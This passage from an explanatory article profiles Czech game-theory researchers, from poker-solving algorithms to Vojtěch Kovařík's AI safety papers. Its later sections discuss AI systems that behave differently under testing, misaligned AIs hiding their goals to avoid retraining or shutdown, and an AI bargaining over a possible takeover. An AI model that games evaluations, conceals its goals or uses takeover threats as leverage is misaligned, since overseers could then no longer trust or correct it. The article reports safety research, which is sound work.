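They tried two designs. In the simpler one, the network chooses the strategy directly. It performed well on the kind of game it had trained on, but nothing guarantees that it will approach equilibrium. In the other, the network predicts the next round's regrets, and the program adds the prediction to the regrets so far before applying the usual rule:

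σ(a) = (R(a) + p(a))⁺ / Σ (R(b) + p(b))⁺,

where R is the total regret, p the prediction and ⁺ again replaces negative numbers with 0. Good predictions speed up the solving, and even with bad ones the average regret still tends to zero. On river poker, the last betting round of hold'em, the trained algorithms improved on untrained versions by more than a factor of ten. That gain applies to games like those used in training. Sychrovský and colleagues themselves point out that no algorithm can be best on every kind of problem.

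In the 2025 follow-up, Sychrovský and colleagues extended the method to self-play, in which both players learn at once. The original training objective treats the opponent's behaviour as fixed, which can make the two strategies cycle in self-play. The new objective accounts for the opponent's reaction, and the network can combine information from all of a game's decision points. The trained algorithms considerably outperformed the best existing ones on small matrix games and river poker.

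### EquiLibre and the researchers' careers

*Learning not to Regret* lists Šustr at both CTU and EquiLibre Technologies, a Prague company whose programs trade on stock markets. The 2025 paper lists him only at CTU. This is weak evidence that he had left the company, because the same paper lists Schmid, who co-founded EquiLibre, only at Charles University.

According to Tech.eu's *Ex-DeepMind researchers land record Creandum funding to scale AI agents for Nasdaq*, three former DeepMind researchers founded EquiLibre in 2022. In July 2026, after a new funding round, the company put its value at more than $500 million. Its agents use reinforcement learning, and the company said they trade billions of dollars a day through a partnership with a trading firm.

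EquiLibre's founders came from outside Lisý's group. In UK Forum's *From Poker, to Google, to the New York Stock Exchange* (2025), Schmid recalls that he and Matej Moravčík, as undergraduates at Charles University, began writing programs to play online poker for them. They perfected DeepStack during a research stay in Alberta, and Schmid then spent five years at DeepMind. He says EquiLibre's trading algorithms are similar to those they used for games, though markets are much noisier.

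Lisý co-wrote DeepStack with Schmid. The extension of continual resolving to other games and the work on value functions came through Lisý, while Šustr's work on soundness and faster solving, and his link to EquiLibre, came through Schmid. The company's public account does not connect its trading to Monte Carlo Continual Resolving or to Seitz's value functions.

Seitz had interrupted his studies by 2022. None of the papers by him or Šustr described here is about AI safety.

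### Exploiting weaker opponents

David Milec, Ondřej Kubíček and Lisý have since used continual resolving for another purpose, to win more from weak opponents than equilibrium play does. Czech Technical University's page *Ing. David Milec* lists two papers on this.

The first, from 2021, concerns opponents who usually prefer better actions but sometimes choose worse ones, a pattern that describes human behaviour well. Milec, Lisý and two colleagues proved that computing the best strategy against such opponents is hard. They then found a variant of CFR that exploits these opponents better than the earlier version did and loses less to a perfectly rational opponent.

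In the second paper, from 2024, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý combined limited lookahead with a model of the particular opponent. One of their methods approximates a best response to that model, which is risky because a best response can be very exploitable. The other lets the user decide how much protection to give up for larger winnings. Existing techniques for making this trade-off failed when combined with limited lookahead, so they developed a new one. It beat several alternatives in small games and did better than the leading methods against Slumbot, a strong poker program that computes its strategy in advance.

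## Vojtěch Kovařík's game theory and writing on AI safety

Kovařík moved into AI safety from the game-solving research at CTU. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied threats to humanity's survival, and was a postdoctoral researcher in Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. He is now back in Prague, at CTU and Charles University. In their project, Understanding the Limitations of AI Oversight, he and the computer scientist Tomáš Gavenčiak study how far people can control AI systems by observing the systems' behaviour. Kovařík can supervise doctoral students at CTU, according to the project's website.

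### Paying to predict the other player

Anyone who has an AI agent's source code can run a copy of it and see what it will do, which nobody can do with a human negotiator. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, worked out how this changes a game. They start from any two-player game and give the first player one extra action, "simulate". If she uses it, she learns which action the other player is about to take, responds as well as she can and pays a fixed cost. Her payoff when he is about to take action b is

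u₁(simulate, b) = max u₁(a, b) − c,

where c is the cost and the maximum runs over her ordinary actions a. The other player either never learns whether she simulated or can't react to it.

The paper's main application is trust. The numbers below are made up to illustrate this. A player can trust a partner or walk away. The partner acts through an AI agent, which the player can simulate, but doing so lowers her payoff by 0.1. Each cell gives her payoff first.

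| | Partner cooperates | Partner betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Walk away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulate** | 0.9, 1 | −0.1, 0 |

Without the last row, the player deciding whether to trust her partner walks away. She expects him to betray her, because he would earn 2 by betraying her and only 1 by cooperating.

With the last row, she can't simply simulate every time. The partner would then always cooperate, she could save 0.1 by trusting him blindly, and he would start betraying her again. In equilibrium both players randomise, and each player's probabilities leave the other indifferent between two actions.

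Let s be the probability that she simulates, and suppose that she otherwise trusts him. Cooperating earns the partner 1 in either case. Betraying earns him 2 if she trusts and 0 if she simulates. He is indifferent when

1 = 2(1 − s), so s = 1/2.

Let q be the probability that he betrays her. Blind trust earns her (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. Simulating earns her 1 if he cooperates and 0 if he would have betrayed her, minus the cost. She is indifferent when

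1 − 2q = (1 − q) − 0.1, so q = 0.1.

She therefore simulates half the time and trusts him the other half, and he betrays her 10% of the time. Her payoff is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and his is 1, whereas both get 0 without simulation.

The cost of simulating appears only in the second equation, so it affects only his behaviour. If it fell to 0.01, she would still simulate half the time, but he would betray her only 1% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues proved more generally that, apart from jumps at a limited number of threshold costs, an equilibrium keeps the simulating player's strategy constant as the cost changes, while the other player's strategy changes linearly.

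The bad outcome is still possible. If the partner betrays her at least 90% of the time, simulating is not worth 0.1 to her, and she walks away. Simulation adds a good equilibrium, but the players may not reach it.

In the paper's example, Alice considers letting a company's AI assistant manage her $100,000 in savings. Honest management would earn a $50,000 profit for them to share, but the company could instead instruct the assistant to steal everything. If simulating the assistant costs $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the company chooses theft 7% of the time and Alice simulates five times in six. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

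Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation helps in a class of such games, those in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium if the partner could publicly commit to an action. Except in some games with tied payoffs, simulation then creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any in the original game, provided it reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

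### When prediction does harm

Outside this class, simulation can hurt either player or both. In a zero-sum game it can only help the player who simulates. In matching pennies, a player who could learn her opponent's choice for 0.1 would do so every round and earn 0.9.

More surprisingly, she can lose from being able to simulate even when it is free and she doesn't have to do it. Kovařík and colleagues give this example:

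| | He chooses left | He chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **She chooses up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **She chooses down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for him whatever she does, so she chooses down and gets 2. If he expects her to simulate, he can choose right, knowing that she will see this and respond with up. He then gets 2 instead of 1, and she gets 1 instead of 2.

Simulation hurts both players when their cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping a secret. Suppose a founder invites a partner to join a startup that would earn each of them 100. The partner will keep his share in an account protected by a random four-letter password. The founder would never try to guess it, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send her to jail, so he can safely join. But if she can cheaply simulate his choice of password, she will steal the money. He foresees this and refuses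 to join, so neither earns the 100.

Working out whether simulation helps in an arbitrary game is computationally hard. It is much easier when simulating reduces the simulating player's payoff only slightly and there are no coincidental ties between payoffs, because an algorithm can then find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

Kovařík and colleagues also assume that simulation is perfectly accurate and that the simulated agent is the one the simulating player will deal with. They acknowledge that the other side might hand over false code or change the agent afterwards.

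### A partner who can toss a coin

The 2023 paper makes another strong assumption, that simulation predicts even the outcome of the agent's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the first player learns only the probability of each of the agent's actions, and simulation no longer helps at all in the trust game.

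The illustration above shows why. Suppose the partner plans to send an agent that always cooperates. He could instead send one that cooperates 99% of the time, and she would still trust it after simulating. Simulating lowers her payoff by 0.1 whether or not she then trusts the agent, so she will trust any agent from which she expects at least 0. If the agent cooperates with probability r, trusting it earns her r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1, so r can be as low as one half. The partner does best by sending an agent that cooperates half the time, because he then earns an average of 1.5 when she trusts it. But she gets 0 from trusting that agent and loses 0.1 by simulating it. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and without simulation she walks away as before.

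Kovařík and colleagues proved that in any game where the partner's agent sees the other player's choice before acting, this kind of simulation creates no equilibrium that is better for both players. The trust game counts as such a game because the agent's action matters only if the other player has trusted it.

Simulation helps again if she can trust the agent partially. Here are the paper's payoffs, in thousands of dollars:

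| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Full trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Partial trust** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Walk away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The partner wants full trust, but she will give it only if she expects to earn at least as much as from partial trust. The agent must therefore cooperate about 88% of the time, which earns her about $5,900 on average, enough to pay for a $2,000 simulation. In the resulting equilibrium, the partner usually sends this agent and occasionally sends one that always defects. She sometimes simulates and sometimes gives partial trust without simulating.

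The same paper found benefits in games where the players must coordinate as well as trust each other. It also found cases where learning only the probabilities is better for both players than learning the exact action, because it protects privacy. In the startup example, learning that the partner picks his password at random doesn't help the founder guess it.

### Testing AI systems

Developers who test an AI system before releasing it are in a similar position to the player who simulates. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that such tests will stop being informative about how a system behaves in use unless their designers allow for systems that understand their situation and act strategically. They also argue that game theory can help to check safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely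 to cause unacceptable harm.

They illustrate this with a coding assistant. Suppose its developers think there is an even chance that it is misaligned, meaning that it has goals they did not intend. Suppose also that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time. The chance that it would pass 1,000 tests is then 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If the assistant passes them all, the odds that it is misaligned fall from 1:1 to less than 1 in 20,000. But this calculation treats the 1% as fixed, whatever the developers do. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because the company had programmed them to pollute less during a test, and more passes would not have exposed the problem.

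In the paper's models, testing still helps when such systems can't distinguish tests from real use. It gives developers a substantial chance of catching a misaligned system and limits the harm done by one that passes.

Some critics would wait for more evidence before working on strategic behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues reply that such behaviour might go unnoticed and that solutions could take time to develop. A harder objection is that tests will eventually fail for far more capable systems, so improving the tests creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues accept that this could happen but consider the evidence far from conclusive. They also warn against mistaking a result about a simple model for a result about the world. The models are therefore more useful for exposing a bad assumption in a safety case than for showing that a system is safe.

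Kovařík's forum profile, VojtaKovarik, lists a December 2025 post titled "Evaluation as a (Cooperation-Enabling?) Tool". The trust example in the 2023 paper supports seeing evaluation as a way to enable cooperation. The partner's payoff rises from 0 to 1 because the other player can check the partner's agent. An honest developer could likewise welcome a test, because customers who would otherwise stay away could then trust the product.

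### Old tools and new ones

Kovařík still uses best responses, Nash equilibrium and randomised strategies, as he did in his work with Lisý. The testing paper, on which Lisý gave feedback, again uses information sets, here as groups of situations that an AI system or its evaluator can't tell apart. The simulation games are related to the Stackelberg games that Durkota used for honeypots. If someone paid the first player to simulate, she would always do it, and her partner would in effect commit to an action before she responded.

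In his work on AI safety, Kovařík now proves theorems about classes of games and illustrates them with examples small enough to solve by hand. He does not use the algorithms from his earlier research, CFR and continual resolving, which compute strategies for particular games that are too large to write out.

His new games are also not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game every equilibrium has the same value, so a poker program only needs to find one. In the trust example, the players get 0 and 0 in one equilibrium and 0.8 and 1 in another, so it matters a great deal which one they reach. Exploitability, which is used to evaluate the card-game programs, doesn't measure this difference.

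Monte Carlo Continual Resolving assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done. The testing paper drops this assumption because a deployed copy of an AI system may not remember that developers tested another copy.

### Can a model show that AI would cause extinction?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider an extreme version, which they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. It is the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They ask what a formal model would have to contain to help determine whether the hypothesis is true, and take no position on the answer themselves.

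They use the analogy of an argument about whether a rocket will miss the Moon. If someone argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives, a model with a stationary Moon can't settle the matter. They apply the same reasoning to a common four-step argument that AI will cause human extinction.

| Step in the argument | What a model needs | Example that lacks it |
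|---|---|---|
| People can't fully specify what they value | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" that are not simply built in | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| An AI with a wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources | Surroundings that an agent can change or dismantle almost anywhere | An online conference space full of fixed objects |
| Extreme disruption would kill people, who depend on their environment | An outcome that represents human extinction | A boat-racing game |
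| Restrictions will fail against a powerful enough AI | At least one realistic way for restrictions to fail, such as effects the designer did not foresee | A model of Earth built in *Minecraft* |

For a rigorous answer, experts must also be able to find strategies in the model and prove that they are near-optimal. Some versions of poker meet this condition but have nothing to do with the four steps. Nobody can solve the real world, although it has everything the four steps need. Each requirement makes a model more complex, so a model that meets them all may be too complex to analyse. Experiments might require building the dangerous systems, so they are not an easy substitute. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that the risk could be real and still be invisible to current scientific methods.

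One possible reply is that an AI need not pursue a fixed goal. It could stay uncertain about what people want and keep learning from their feedback. Kovařík and colleagues consider this promising but point out that an AI could also pursue human approval to the extreme.

Another critic objected that literal extinction is an odd outcome to study, because it depends on remote questions such as whether aliens would pay to preserve human minds. Kovařík thought the objection was fair but answered that the requirements would be much the same for other catastrophes.

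The most serious objection to the paper's pessimism, which its own conclusion acknowledges, is that researchers might split the problem into parts and study each with a manageable model. Similarly, the rocket's speed and the Moon's orbit don't have to come from the same model. The paper doesn't prove that the four steps can't be studied this way, so its pessimistic claim remains a conjecture. The claim also concerns AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, and such AI may never exist.

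In forum comments, Kovařík wrote that he knew of no detailed, convincing argument that AI threatens human survival, and put the chance that alignment is hard at between 10% and 99%. He thought people should therefore be debating whether to be very careful just in case.

### Companies and the people in them

Kovařík's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (2025) starts from the observation that, in purely financial terms, a company loses no more from the end of the world than from bankruptcy. Suppose a company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. If its value falls in proportion to its market share, a company that cared only about money would risk destroying the world, because the expected loss is 10% of its value rather than 20%.

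Kovařík argues that a company could make this choice even if every employee preferred the other. Suppose people's estimates of the risk vary widely around the true 10%. If the company hires only those with low estimates, its staff will sincerely believe that the gamble is acceptable. Employees who object may expect to be replaced by someone who will comply, so objecting seems pointless unless many do it together. The company can also divide the relevant facts among teams that rarely talk. Nobody has to plan any of this, because competition favours companies whose habits protect their profits.

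Kovařík offers these mechanisms as possibilities and doesn't claim to know how strong they are. One commenter, leogao, who works at OpenAI, agreed that selective hiring was "very real" but doubted that dividing up information mattered much. He said that OpenAI rarely fires people for worrying about extinction, and that most of those who leave feel sidelined or unhappy. This fits the argument fairly well, because Kovařík had suggested that worried employees might leave on their own.

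The best objection came from another commenter, who said that many employees think their company is taking risks for a good reason, because a less responsible company would gain power if theirs went bankrupt. On this view, they approve of the gamble, so nobody has overridden their preferences. The same commenter found it worrying that people at so many different AI companies believe this about their own employer. They can't all be right, and Kovařík's point about hiring may help explain why they all believe it.

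### Trading with misaligned AI

In August 2026 Kovařík proposed a research agenda on trading with AI systems that are only partially misaligned. A developer who discovers such a system today will probably retrain it or shut it down, so the system's best option is to hide its goals. Kovařík argues that both sides could often do better with a deal.

One of his deliberately simplified examples is a chatbot that has come to enjoy swearing at users. It could agree to warn its developers when this tendency appeared elsewhere and to cooperate with their safety measures, in exchange for being allowed to write some rude blog posts for people who want to read them. In another example, an AI that tried to take over the world would have a 20% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of destroying the world by accident. It offers not to try in return for a quarter of what there is to divide. If the developers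 reveal defences that cut its chance of success to 5%, they can offer it less. Better safety measures reduce what developers have to offer, which gives companies a financial reason to invest in them.

There is still no reliable way to make such deals. Kovařík suggests that each side could send a trusted delegate into a sealed negotiation and learn only the result. An AI could then reveal its goals to the delegates without the developers using them against it. Developers could also build a record of keeping their promises, and independent organisations could hold resources on an AI's behalf.

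One worry is that every new misaligned AI will ask for a share until nothing is left. Kovařík answers that people who keep building misaligned AIs deserve that outcome, but this doesn't protect the many people who had no say in building these AIs. He also recognises that giving misaligned AIs a share could reward threats, and he leaves open how to prevent this.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* identifies credible commitment as a fundamental challenge. In its main example, developers ask an AI to help make future systems safe and pay it by donating to a foundation that furthers its interests. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a deal's feasibility depends roughly on the product of both sides' gains and the credibility of both sides' offers. People may have to offer ten times as much if the AI sees only a 10% chance that they will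 keep their word. Developers can run copies of an AI to see whether it would keep a promise, but the AI can't run a copy of the company, so simulation addresses only one side of this problem.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* makes a narrower proposal that needs less bargaining. As long as developers have not caught an AI behaving dangerously, they would consider satisfying its unintended preferences when this takes few resources, does not make the AI much less useful, and does not risk giving it more ambitious goals. The proposal might cover the chatbot that likes to swear, but it would not cover the AI that wants a quarter of the world.
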